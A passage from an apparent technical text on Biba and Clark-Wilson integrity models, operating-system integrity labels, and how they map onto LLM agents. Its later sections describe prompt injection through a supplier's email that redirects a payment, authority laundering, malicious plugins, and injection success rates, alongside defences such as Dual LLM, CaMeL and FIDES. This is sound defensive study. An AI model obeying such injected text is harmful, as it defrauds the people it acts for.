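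The figure of 4,200 can enter the ledger once the program accepts it, whereas strict integrity would have kept it out. But no triple for the "record invoice" program includes the bank details, so that program cannot change them. The payment program gets the account number from the bank details, not from the invoice. The email's line about a new bank account therefore has no effect unless the supplier clerk believes it and enters the change.

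If the clerk does, the company pays 4,200 to the fraudster and the ledger matches the last column of the table. The two totals agree, and so does the bank statement, because 45,800 is in the account. The only evidence of a problem is in the supplier's records, which show 4,200 still unpaid. An IVP would find the fraud only if it included asking the supplier.

Auditors do check records against outside evidence. The assurance group mentioned that a bank's auditors write to customers to ask them to confirm their balances. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* describes the same kind of check for stock lists and ledgers, which people can compare with a count of the goods and the money. In their later comments, Clark and Wilson insisted that the IVP should include such outside checks. They accepted that the IVP may detect corruption late, but thought it would still deter people.

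### Why the data should stay valid

Clark and Wilson argued that the rules keep the CDIs valid however many transactions people run. Their argument resembles mathematical induction. Let s₀ be the state of all the CDIs when an IVP runs, and let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the states after each later TP:

1. The IVP confirmed that s₀ was valid (C1).
2. Only a TP can change a CDI (E1), so s₁ is the result of running the first TP on s₀.
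3. People certified that this TP takes a valid state to a valid state (C2), whatever input it receives (C5). So s₁ is valid.
4. The same reasoning takes s₁ to s₂, and so on to sₙ.

The argument assumes that the TPs run one at a time, because the data need not be valid halfway through a TP. Suppose the payment program has reduced cash to 45,800 but has not yet reduced the debts from 16,200. Another program then recalculates owners' equity as assets minus debts, subtracting 16,200 from 80,000 and recording 63,800. When the payment program finishes, the ledger has assets of 80,000 against debts and equity of 75,800. Either program would have left the books balanced if it had run alone. Clark and Wilson noted that most modern database systems prevent this by making overlapping transactions produce the same result as if they had run in sequence.

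Clark and Wilson later observed that a system could start empty, with no data to corrupt, so a valid starting state is easier to secure than it looks. One commenter said the integrity verification procedure (IVP) was necessary only because they did not trust the rest of their method, and they agreed that this was true in practice. A company likewise balances its books every year even if it has controlled every transaction. They saw the IVP as another use of separation of duty, because anyone who wants to corrupt data unnoticed has to defeat both the transformation procedures (TPs) and the IVP.

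The assurance group doubted that an IVP would be so independent, because people would probably write it as a mirror image of the TP's specification. Most specification errors are omissions, so the IVP would fail to check whatever the TP's designers forgot. This applies to checks within the records. Counting the stock or writing to the supplier does not depend on the TP's specification in the same way.

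The group's most serious doubt was about the word "valid". If it means only that the books balance, users could corrupt the accounts in any way that kept the books balanced. A richer definition makes step 3 harder to justify, because people certify each TP for the particular CDIs it handles, while the conclusion is about all the CDIs together.

For example, the company might keep a separate list of unpaid invoices, which should add up to the debts in the ledger. A payment program certified only for the ledger would reduce the debts to 12,000 and keep the books in balance. But the list would still add up to 16,200, and somebody might pay the invoice again. The group suspected that few useful properties hold for a whole system just because every transaction preserves them locally. It challenged Clark and Wilson to prove the induction for even a trivial system and have a theorem-proving program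 check the proof.

The induction is sound if "valid" covers every CDI and people certify each TP against that full definition. The workshop objected that this may be impossible for a real business. Even if a company succeeds, people could still act on wrong figures, because, as the assurance group pointed out, an uncertified display program could show a manager a wrong balance when the stored one was right.

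### The objections to Biba

Clark and Wilson described their scheme in Biba's terms as having two integrity levels, with UDIs below CDIs. Their first objection was that in Biba's model only a security officer or a trusted process could turn a UDI into a CDI. They considered this unrealistic because data input is the most common thing a system does and should not depend on a mechanism essentially outside the model.

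Their own model makes the conversion part of the rules. A company that receives 300 invoices a day does not need an officer to approve each one, because the officer certifies the program that checks them. C5 specifies what the program must do with input that fails. The conversion still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide whether the program's checks are good enough, but they decide once for each version of the program rather than for each invoice.

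Clark and Wilson also objected that Biba had no equivalent of E1. A label does not record which programs may change an item, so the axioms treat a payment program and a text editor alike if they have the same level. Steven Lipner had tried in 1982 to express commercial rules with labels, using categories to separate ordinary users from systems programmers and production programs from others. Clark and Wilson thought he came closer than Biba. But his scheme attached lists of users to programs and to data separately, so it still had no way to let only particular programs change a particular item.

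Clark and Wilson cited Multics as support for having two mechanisms. Multics had labels for military use and a separate hardware feature, called protection rings, that could ensure that only authorised programs changed a database. This design shows that the two goals can call for different tools, but it does not rule out a single tool that serves both.

### The cost of certification

The E rules are the same for every application, but the C rules require new work for each one. Certification is usually manual, with some help from automated tools. Clark and Wilson wrote that it is "complex, prone to error, and must be repeated after each program change". If a programmer alters one line of the payment program, someone has to verify again that it keeps the books valid. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted as few certification rules as possible, and they made moving work from certification to enforcement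 a goal for researchers.

A triple can allow the finance manager to run the payment program, but it can't require the manager to wait until the warehouse has recorded the delivery. The only way to enforce the order of the four purchasing steps was to store a status flag in a CDI and have each program test it. The company's policy is then part of the code, and anyone checking whether it is still in force has to read that code. Limits on amounts raise the same problem, as in the assurance group's example of a company that requires one signature on cheques under $1,000 and two on larger ones.

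IBM automated part of C3. Its Advanced Administrative System had tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. According to Murray's account in Katzke and Ruthberg, an early audit found many users whose combinations of permissions went against good practice. The developers replied that the users' managers were responsible for this. But as the number of transaction types grew, no manager could know all the conflicts.

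IBM then built a conflict matrix, in which the owner of each transaction type listed the others that the same person should not have. At first the system only warned managers who were about to grant a conflicting pair. Later audits still found too many exceptions, so IBM made the system block such grants, and only the security administrators for the application or the whole system could override it. Murray concluded that in any complex system the machine has to enforce separation of duty, because too few people know enough to certify it.

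The matrix works only if each person has one account. Murray also describes what happened when applications on the same system had built-in rules about who could hold which permissions. When somebody's job required two permissions that the rules kept apart, managers gave that person two user accounts. The managers meant no harm, but the controls no longer worked. Clark and Wilson acknowledged the difficulty. It is people who commit fraud, and a computer cannot tell by itself whether two accounts belong to the same person. The only remedy they could offer was to require two people to register each new user.

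Clark and Wilson offered no way to automate C2. They wrote that the system can ensure that only the payment program changes the ledger, but not that the program performs a well-formed transaction. Someone has to check that by comparing the program with the company's policy.

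## Whether integrity labels leave an operating system usable

Integrity labels require much less human work than Clark and Wilson's model, because a reference monitor can apply Biba's rules to programs that nobody has certified. But they make a system harder to use, because ordinary work constantly mixes trusted and untrusted data. Biba warned that under the low-water mark policy a program could lock itself out of its own files. Everything on a labelled system might end up at the lowest integrity level, or administrators might have to exempt so many programs that the labels protected little.

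Four systems from the 2000s provide some evidence. Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, described an add-on for the Linux kernel. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, defined a property called CW-Lite and checked it on SELinux, a security module for Linux. Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, built another Linux system, UMIP. Microsoft has included integrity levels in Windows since Vista. The four differ mainly in how they treat a trusted process, meaning a running program, that reads untrusted data:

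| System | When a trusted process reads untrusted data | Nearest of Biba's policies |
|---|---|---|
| LOMAC | the process drops to the low level | low-water mark |
| UMIP | the process drops to the low level | low-water mark |
| Windows | the process keeps its level | ring |
| CW-Lite on SELinux | the system refuses the read, unless the developer has marked that input as filtered | strict integrity, with exceptions |

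### How a session sinks to the low level

LOMAC has two integrity levels, high for the system's own programs and the configuration files in /etc, and low for network connections and ordinary users' files. A low process cannot modify a high file. A high process that reads a low file or the network becomes low and stays low. Files keep their levels, and a new process starts at the level of the process that created it.

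Label creep is the drift of more and more of a system toward the restrictive end of the scale as data mix. With integrity labels the drift is downward. Suppose the administrator of the company's payments machine logs in at its keyboard to change a setting:

1. The administrator's shell, the program that accepts typed commands, starts high, because LOMAC puts the administrator's home directory at the high level.
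2. The administrator opens a settings file in /etc with a simple text editor. The editor inherits the high level and could save changes.
3. With the file still open, the administrator uses the same editor to look at a supplier's note in a clerk's directory. The editor drops to low.
4. The administrator tries to save the settings, and LOMAC refuses.
5. The administrator starts a second editor, which is high because the shell is still high, and finishes the job. The administrator then has the shell itself read a line of the note. The shell drops to low, and so does everything it starts afterwards.
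6. To change another setting, the administrator has to log in again.

The note may have been harmless. Fraser acknowledged that LOMAC cannot detect whether a program that has read low-integrity data has been compromised or still runs properly. The creep stops at the end of the session because files never change level. A version for BSD, another Unix-like family, is more lenient because it lets a program start at a lower level and keep the ability to rise again, according to DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*.

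Ordinary users' shells drop to the low level almost at once because they read start-up files from low home directories. Fraser intended this. The boundary between the levels roughly matches the Unix boundary between root, the administrator's account, and everyone else, so LOMAC mostly blocks what Unix would have blocked anyway. But if an attacker gains root's privileges in a low process, Unix alone would let that process change anything, while LOMAC still stops it from changing high files.

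LOMAC therefore stays usable by putting nearly all of a user's work at the low level from the start, where it gets no protection. If a clerk kept the company's ledger in a home directory, a hijacked email program could alter it. Fraser had tried putting most users' files at a middle level, but files that email programs and browsers had to modify stayed at the low level. Users needed a separate text editor for each of the two levels and had to choose the right one each time. He left the middle level out of the 2001 prototype.

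### Why some programs have to be exempt

Some programs are meant to write low-integrity data into high-integrity files. For example, pump fetches the machine's settings from a server on the network and writes them into /etc, and syslogd records messages from low-integrity processes in the high-integrity system log. LOMAC would stop both from working, so it keeps a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes.

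The most important entry on the list is sshd, the program that accepts remote logins. It has to read from the network before it can start a session. Without an exemption, it would drop to low at the first message and every session it started would be low too, so nobody could administer the machine remotely, even as root. With the exemption, a remote administrator's shell stays high because only sshd reads from the network. But if an attacker takes over sshd, LOMAC will not stop the attacker from changing any part of the system.

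UMIP uses narrower exemptions. A program can be allowed to keep its level after reading the network, after receiving messages from low processes on the same machine, or after reading low files. An administrator grants each permission separately, so sshd can keep its level after reading the network but still drop if it reads a low file. Other programs drop as usual but keep access to particular files. For example, the file-transfer server can still read the encrypted password file because it has to check logins. An attacker who makes the server start a shell loses that access, but code injected into the server itself keeps it.

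The sample policy for a server that handled web pages, email, printing and file sharing had 17 entries. Four programs were exempt from some kind of demotion: sshd, the software updater, and two programs for viewing or editing text. The other 13 had extra permissions. Li, Mao and Chen argued that exempting sshd still leaves administrators better off, because attackers could take over the machine through one program instead of through every network service. They added that the web server is much more complicated than sshd and probably has more bugs.

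The text viewers are on the list because UMIP labels a file's importance and quality separately, as Purdue University's notes recommend. Ordinary file permissions determine whether a file needs protection, and a spare permission bit records whether a low process has written to it. A system log can therefore be both protected and contaminated. An administrator who reads such a log would drop to low, so UMIP exempts the viewer. This exemption is in tension with UMIP's own assumption that programs have bugs and that an attacker who can feed them input can exploit them, because an attacker can often influence what goes into a log.

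### Why Windows lets trusted programs read down

Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. Standard users' programs run at medium and programs with administrator rights at high. Windows treats any object without a label as medium. By default every object has a "no write up" rule, so a low process cannot change a medium file even if the file's ordinary permissions would allow it. No matching rule prevents reading down. According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, a high process may read or execute low objects, and its level does not fall afterwards. The one exception is a program file labelled low, which always starts as a low process, even when an administrator runs it.

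Microsoft rejected the low-water mark because of the way Windows manages open files. When a program opens a file, Windows gives it a handle, which lets it keep using the file without another permission check. A high process may hold handles to many protected files when it opens a low file and is demoted. If Windows closed those handles, the program could fail in the middle of its work. If Windows left them open, other low processes could tamper with the demoted program and reach the protected files through it. LOMAC avoids this problem by checking every write, which is why the administrator in the example could open the settings file but then couldn't save it.

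The Windows rule leaves application developers to deal with Biba's indirect threats. Microsoft assumes that programs handling untrusted data run at a lower level or verify the data before using it, but nothing in Windows enforces this. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, most applications run at medium and can interact with one another without restriction. An accounting program at medium that opened a malicious invoice could still corrupt a medium ledger.

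Compatibility also weakened the boundary between medium and high integrity. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that an administrator's medium and high programs can both write to the administrator's personal section of the registry, where Windows stores settings. A medium program can therefore change settings that a high program may later read.

### Finding the bad exceptions in SELinux

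In the policies that Shankar and colleagues examined, SELinux gives every process and object a type instead of ranking them by level. A policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of object, and SELinux refuses everything else. This is flexible enough to express something close to Clark and Wilson's rule that only certain programs may change certain data. But the default policy of August 2004 had more than 5,000 rules for the base system alone, and the full policy with all applications was about ten times larger. Nobody can tell by reading a list that long whether untrusted data can reach a trusted program.

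Shankar and colleagues wanted a property that a tool could check. They considered Biba's model too strict, since programs such as web servers must accept untrusted input, and Clark and Wilson's too laborious, since someone has to verify the whole program. CW-Lite keeps the rule about flows between processes and drops the verification. A trusted process s satisfies it if, for every other process sᵢ and every input point I of s,

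flow(sᵢ, s, I) and not filter(s, I) together imply int(sᵢ) ≥ int(s)

Here flow(sᵢ, s, I) means that information can pass from sᵢ to s through I, filter(s, I) means that s checks the information it receives through I, and int is the integrity level. Untrusted data may enter a program only where the program filters it.

To enforce this, the researchers modified SELinux so that each process has two types. The ordinary type accepts input only from trusted processes. The program switches to the other type only while opening an input that its developer has marked as filtered. A tool called Gokyo then searches the policy for any remaining path from an untrusted process. CW-Lite relies on the developer's mark and does not check that the filter works, a task that Clark and Wilson's rule C5 gives to a human certifier.

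Shankar and colleagues applied the method to OpenSSH, the software that includes sshd, and to a file-transfer server, using the strict policy that came with Fedora Core 4 Linux. After they set aside the conflicts they could resolve from knowledge of the system, 15 read permissions for OpenSSH's privileged parts remained in question. Their configuration needed only three. One unnecessary rule let those parts read a terminal device to which 200 untrusted types of process could write. Many errors came from convenience macros, which grant a large block of permissions even when a program needs only a few.

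Other conflicts required a decision about whether to trust a whole program or exclude it. The program that fetches network settings could write to a file that OpenSSH read, and researchers had already found vulnerabilities in programs of this kind. LOMAC had exempted its equivalent program. Shankar and colleagues excluded the program from their system, but noted that another administrator might decide to trust it. Experts writing exceptions by hand had made mistakes that went unnoticed until a tool checked for them, though two applications under one policy are too few to show how common such errors are.

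### How much inconvenience the tests found

Speed was not a serious obstacle. LOMAC raised the time to compile a Linux kernel by 3.1%, from 269.6 to 278.1 seconds, although it slowed one benchmark of starting programs by 16.4%. UMIP's overhead was 5% or less on most tests.

There is much less evidence on whether people could work normally. Fraser reported one accidental test and no formal usability study. His laboratory's chief scientist ran LOMAC on his workstation but had to turn it off in late January 2001 while Fraser fixed a serious bug. Fraser reinstalled it on 31 January, forgot to tell anyone, and learned 11 days later that nobody had noticed, though the scientist had used the machine only lightly in that time.

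That version was also incomplete. It treated all temporary files as low, so the editor Emacs and the compiler gcc could not run at the high level. And it did not control memory mapping, which let a process change a file by writing to memory and so bypass the labels. A reference monitor has to check every access, and adding the missing checks might have made LOMAC more noticeable to users.

Li, Mao and Chen ran UMIP on their research group's server for a few months and needed few exceptions. The users were security researchers, so the trial did not test UMIP on the non-experts it was meant for. Nine years later, Shan (2016), in *Compatible and Usable Mandatory Access Control for Good-enough OS Security*, still said that non-experts had not accepted this kind of protection because of its poor compatibility and usability, though he was proposing a replacement.

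### What a partial policy contains

The defenders' best example is the web browser, which constantly reads data from strangers. Windows Vista can run Internet Explorer at the low integrity level, in Protected Mode. An attacker who takes over the browser cannot change the user's documents, which are at the medium level. To keep existing software working, Windows redirects some of the browser's writes to separate low-level locations, according to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista*. Before Vista, most applications ran with full administrator rights, so the same attacker could have altered the operating system. The protection works much better against tampering than against theft. Windows mainly blocks lower-level processes from reading the memory of higher-level ones, so the hijacked browser may still be able to read the documents. Microsoft describes the mechanism as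 "not intended as an application sandbox".

Li, Mao and Chen also argued that a list of users and programs is not enough without labels. Suppose an attacker takes over a file-transfer server that runs as root. The server starts a shell, the shell starts a program called insmod, and insmod loads the attacker's code into the kernel. A check of only the user and the current program would approve every step, because servers sometimes have good reason to start a shell, administrators use shells to start insmod, and insmod is meant to load code into the kernel. UMIP blocks the last step because the server's low integrity level passes to the shell and then to insmod.

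The researchers tested this by giving an attacker a root shell over the network. With UMIP on, the attacker could not install either of two well-known rootkits (tools for keeping hidden control of a machine), email out the password file, or change a user's web pages. Without UMIP, the attacker installed both rootkits and stole the password file.

All of these results are compatible with the critics' objection, which concerns the exempt programs. The attacker's shell came from a program that had no exemption and had already dropped to the low level. No test started from a compromised sshd, which would have kept its high level and could have installed the rootkits. Neither Fraser nor Li, Mao and Chen counted break-ins on machines in everyday use, so their results do not show how often attackers would break in through exempt programs.

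## How the models map onto an AI agent

The payments agent is in much the same position as sshd. It is useful only if it can read what strangers send and then act on trusted records, so a strict policy either stops its work or exempts it. But sshd is a single program with a fixed job, whereas an agent is part ordinary software and part trained model. The table sets each classical element against its counterpart in the invoice example:

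| Classical element | Counterpart in the agent | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | the model with its current prompt | Partial | One prompt holds text from sources of very different trustworthiness. |
| Object | emails, the ledger, bank details, saved memory | Good | Each is a separate item that a monitor can protect. |
| Integrity level | a label on each text, based on its source | Partial | A user may paste a stranger's text into a trusted message. |
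| Reading | tool output enters the prompt | Partial | Text that the model reads for information can act as an instruction. |
| Modifying | a tool call that changes the ledger | Good | The call has a fixed format, and ordinary software can refuse it. |
| Invoking | a call to a tool or another agent | Partial | The reply may contain a stranger's text, as with a web search. |
| CDI | the ledger and the bank details | Good | These are the same data as before. |
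| UDI | the email, and every value the model writes | Good | Rule C5 already deals with input that nobody vouches for. |
| TP | the "record invoice" program | Partial | The program fits, but the model that decides when to run it does not. |
| IVP | balancing the books, writing to suppliers | Partial | This works for the ledger but not for the agent's memory. |
| User triple | (finance manager, authorise payment, {ledger, bank details}) | Partial | The user could be the manager or the agent. |
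| Certifier | whoever reviews the tools' code | Absent for the model | Nobody can compare trained weights with a specification line by line. |

The parts of the integrity models that fit an agent well all concern data or tool calls, which ordinary software can handle the same way whether the user is a clerk or an AI model. Some developers build on this by keeping the AI model outside the transaction. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), the model only proposes an action, and separate software checks the proposal against declared constraints before committing it to an append-only log. This is close to a TP that writes the log required by rule C4. *Cordon* (2026) groups a task's tool calls, local changes and pending external effects so that the system can commit them or roll them back together.

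### One subject that reads everything

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw and similar agents, which run continuously on a user's own computer. It compares the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, to a process's address space, the memory that belongs to one running program. An operating system keeps other programs out of that memory. Nothing comparable separates the user's request from a supplier's email once both are in the context window, so the email carries the same authority as the request.

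Conventional programs also hold trusted and untrusted data side by side, but they normally treat an email as an instruction only because of a bug. Databases once had a weakness similar to that of agents, and developers fixed it with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "record an invoice for ___", and then sends the value separately. If a fraudster writes "4,200; delete the ledger" as the amount, the database treats the whole phrase as the amount. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this works because a query language has a grammar that distinguishes commands from values, which natural language lacks.

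A monitor cannot easily make up for this because enforcement has to be as fine-grained as the policy, a principle from Biba's MITRE report. If a policy protects parts of a file, a mechanism that can only open or close the whole file cannot implement it. An agent's policy needs to distinguish between sentences, but a monitor that controls only the whole prompt and the resulting tool call has to treat the agent as a unit. Narisetty and colleagues apply the low-water mark to the agent as a whole, so an agent that has read untrusted text may not authorise a high-integrity action.

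The effect can outlast a session because many agents save notes to a file and load them when they start. If the agent saves a note after reading the supplier's email, the note has a low level, and every later session that loads it starts low too. Similarly, ordinary users' shells in LOMAC dropped to a low level when they read start-up files from low home directories.

One remedy is to split the agent into two subjects. *PerMIT* (2026) gives one part the tools but only restricted access to memory, and the other read access to the whole memory but no tools. The two parts must still exchange something for the email to be useful, and Biba's theorem T3.2 applies to whatever they exchange. Systems that track a label for each value outside the model take the division further.

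### Errors that begin inside the model

Suppose the agent reads only trusted files but enters 42,000 for an invoice of 4,200. Every read and write complied with the axioms. This is an internal threat, which Biba left to program verification. Labels can protect the model from outside corruption, but his policies only preserve good behaviour that someone has already established, and nobody has established it for a language model in the sense he meant.

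Biba's examples of internal threats were programs that changed their own code, deliberately or by accident. An agent with a memory file can similarly change its own later behavior. If it wrongly notes that one supplier states its prices in thousands, it may follow that note next month and multiply a correct bill by 1,000. All three of Biba's policies allow the agent to write the note, because the agent and its memory are at the same integrity level.

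Clark and Wilson's model handles the misread invoice better. It treats whatever the AI model writes as a UDI, so the "record invoice" program would check 42,000 against the order and reject it. This check requires an independent figure. A consultant's bill for advice may have no agreed price and no delivery to count, so the program could check little beyond whether the amount is a number.

### The confused deputy

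Rule E2 assumes that the system knows which user is running a program. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this assumption can fail even with an ordinary program. Hardy's employer, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. It let its compiler write files in the compiler's own directory to record statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose BILL, the file in the compiler's directory where Tymshare kept its billing information. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

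The compiler did what its programmers intended. Its authority came from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for each file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to change BILL would have no such capability to give.

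An agent that works for the finance manager also has two sources of authority, the manager's request and its own access to the bank. If the triple names the manager, a payment prompted by a stranger's email counts as the manager's. If it names the agent, anyone who can influence the agent can use its permissions, as the Tymshare user did with the compiler's. Niu and colleagues found that the agents they examined use one shared set of credentials for outbound calls, whatever source prompted them.

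Clark and Wilson's triples would have protected BILL, since nobody would have listed an ordinary user, the compiler and BILL together. They would not have protected STAT, because the compiler recorded statistics there for every user, so every user's triple would have had to include it. A user could then have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the output file, unless a certifier had thought of that input. The finance manager's triple likewise has to cover every supplier's bank details, so an email could still cause a payment to go to the wrong supplier.

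Capabilities would limit the damage, since the manager could give the agent only the right to pay one supplier up to 4,200. Tymshare's programmers could decide in advance which capability the compiler would use for each file, but an agent with capabilities for 20 suppliers chooses among them after reading the email, which could influence its choice.

### Authority laundering

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this failure authority laundering, in which a value that should only be evidence selects, authorises, triggers or parameterises an action with consequences. His example is a coding agent that reads the log of an automated test. The agent may use the log to identify which file failed, but the log should not cause it to choose a tool that runs commands on the live database, mark a change as approved, or make a second write.

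Checking the format of a tool call does not prevent this, because a call with the right parameter names and types passes even if an attacker's text supplied the approval. Tracing where a parameter's text came from is not enough either, because the email may have caused the agent to pick a tool whose name comes from a trusted list. Santos-Grueiro counts that choice as derived from the email, much as Denning counted implicit flows as information flows even though nothing is copied.

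His system lets untrusted text influence a protected parameter only through what he calls a typed release, a value that trusted code has validated for one particular field. In the invoice case, the figure of 4,200 could fill the amount field after a check against the order, but not the field that sets the manager's approval limit, even though either field could hold that number. This resembles rule C5, with the added restriction that the validated value can go only to one field. The agent may also copy the email into a comment as evidence, but the text is untrusted again if another agent later reads it and acts on it.

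Making the call at all also needs authority. An email that says "the payment did not arrive, please resend" could cause a second payment of the right amount to the right account. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires each call to have its own single-use permission, tied to the call's exact contents.

In 400 trials with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no action executed without the authority his policy required, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. This result depends on his assumptions that people have classified every field correctly and that the system records every influence on each field. In another 35 trials, the system authorised and executed the action, but the agent still failed the task. Santos-Grueiro excludes the quality of the agent's work from his guarantee, as Biba did with internal threats.

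### Four kinds of integrity

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* divides the problem into four properties. Biba and Clark and Wilson cover different parts of it:

| Property | What it requires | Biba | Clark and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction. | Covered, but bluntly | Partly, since triples limit what an injected instruction can reach |
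| Data-flow integrity | Values in tool calls respect limits on their origin and destination. | Covers origin only | Partly, since C5 checks incoming values |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant text does not change the agent's decisions. | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares. | Partly, since a low-level tool cannot change high-level data | Covered, if people certify every version of every tool |

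Of Biba's policies, only strict integrity and the low-water mark protect instruction integrity, since the ring policy lets an agent read an email and then act on it. The first two block an injected order by blocking every high-integrity action that depends on the email. Neither provides for a user who deliberately delegates, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe on a web page. The four-part scheme allows actions that stay within such a delegation.

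Data-flow integrity is partly a secrecy requirement. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends passwords from a settings file in an outbound email. Biba's axioms would allow that leak, but the Bell–LaPadula rules address it.

Tool integrity matters because many agents load add-ons written by strangers. Niu and colleagues report that researchers have found more than 1,184 malicious add-ons on OpenClaw's official marketplace. In Niu and colleagues' own tests, malicious plugins succeeded every time on every platform without extra defences, whichever model the agent used. These plugins run inside the agent's software with its privileges, so they can interfere with the software that is supposed to check them. The check then no longer meets Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

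Neither classical model covers judgement. Suppose the manager asks the agent to choose the best of three quotes for chairs, and one supplier adds that leading companies regard it as the most reliable in the trade. The agent picks that supplier. It followed the manager's instruction, the supplier is on the approved list and the price is correct. Labels could block the choice only by keeping the agent from acting on any quote, and a certified program cannot tell whether the quote deserved to win. The paper states the requirement as

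J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any added text that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. This is noninterference with an exception, since relevant changes to the quotes may still affect the choice. To apply it, someone has to know which changes are relevant, and that already takes good judgement about chairs.

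The paper argues that the four properties are jointly sufficient because every step of an agent's work involves reasoning, constructing an action or executing it, and at least one property protects each kind of step. This argument addresses attackers, so it doesn't rule out errors the agent makes on its own. An agent that always chose the first quote on the list would satisfy the equation, however bad the quote was. An agent that misread 4,200 as 42,000 with no attacker present could satisfy all four properties and still overpay the supplier by 37,800.

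## The case for tracking trust labels outside the language model

Strict integrity and the low-water mark protect the payments agent only by preventing it from paying the bill. Several newer designs keep Biba's principle that untrusted data must not direct trusted actions, but apply it to individual values instead of the whole agent. Ordinary software around the model records where each value came from and checks that record before a tool runs. The model makes no security decisions, so the protection does not depend on how well the model resists a fraudster's text.

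### Why the labels sit outside the model

Defenders of this approach doubt that a model will ever separate instructions from data reliably enough to guard a bank account. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites tests by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed injected instructions. Across 272,000 attempts, the attacks succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model.

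Low attack success rates are less reassuring when an attacker can try again, as a fraudster can by sending more emails to an accounts department. Narisetty and colleagues quote another Gray Swan test, of Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

These models still resisted most single attempts, but Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends designing for the worst case by assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's prompt controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. A design that is secure under this assumption is secure no matter what the model outputs, just as Biba's theorem holds no matter what the programs do.

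### Two models, only one of which reads the email

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which he calls the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, here called the controller, passes data between them by name. Suppose the manager asks the agent to record the invoice in a supplier's latest email:

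1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller stores it under the name VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the total in VAR1. The controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer, 4,200, as VAR2.
3. The privileged model calls the "record invoice" program with VAR2 as the amount. The controller replaces the name with 4,200 and runs the program.

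An instruction hidden in the email cannot make the privileged model choose a different tool, because the privileged model never reads the email. Biba's strict integrity policy would still forbid step 3, since a value from a low-integrity source reaches a high-integrity record. The pattern gives up that part of Biba's protection but keeps untrusted text from influencing the choice of action.

A fraudster can therefore still corrupt the value. The email might lead the quarantined model to answer 42,000, and the privileged model would pass that on without seeing it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a similar failure of secrecy. An injection makes the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in its answer, and the agent sends the answer to the attacker as part of its ordinary task. To prevent this, the software has to track what each answer came from as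 well as which model produced it.

### CaMeL: a program with a record for every value

CaMeL adds that record. It comes from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything reads untrusted data. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email   = latest_email("the supplier")
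amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", email)
account = look_up_bank_details("the supplier")
pay(account, amount)
```

A conventional interpreter runs the program line by line. It attaches a tag to each value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are not the access tokens that Hardy called capabilities. When the program computes one value from others, the interpreter carries their tags over to the result. Before each tool call, it checks the tags of the arguments against a policy.

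In this program, the account number comes from the company's file and the amount from the email. A policy could accept that combination and refuse a payment whose account number came from the email. According to Narisetty and colleagues, when a task requires an action based on untrusted data, CaMeL asks the user to approve it.

The program works like a parameterised database query, because the command is written before the untrusted value arrives. This approach works only for tasks the privileged model can plan without seeing the data. It also requires developers to rebuild the agent around the interpreter, which Narisetty and colleagues list as a drawback.

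### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. Every piece of data has a two-part label. The integrity part marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part lists the people who may read it.

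These labels form a lattice like Denning's. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who could read both may read it. For example, suppose the manager and the clerk may read a trusted ledger entry, and the clerk and the supplier may read an untrusted email. Text that combines the two is untrusted, and only the clerk may read it. Costa and colleagues write this combination as ⊔, which for integrity is Biba's min with the order reversed.

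When the agent calls a tool f, FIDES gives the result the label

ℓ_result = ℓ_f ⊔ (labels of all arguments) ⊔ (labels of everything f reads)

where ℓ_f is the label of the decision to call f. Labels on the model's own output are harder, because nobody can tell which sentence in a prompt influenced it. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of the entire prompt. Applied to an ordinary agent, this rule is the low-water mark. Once the email enters the prompt, every later decision is untrusted.

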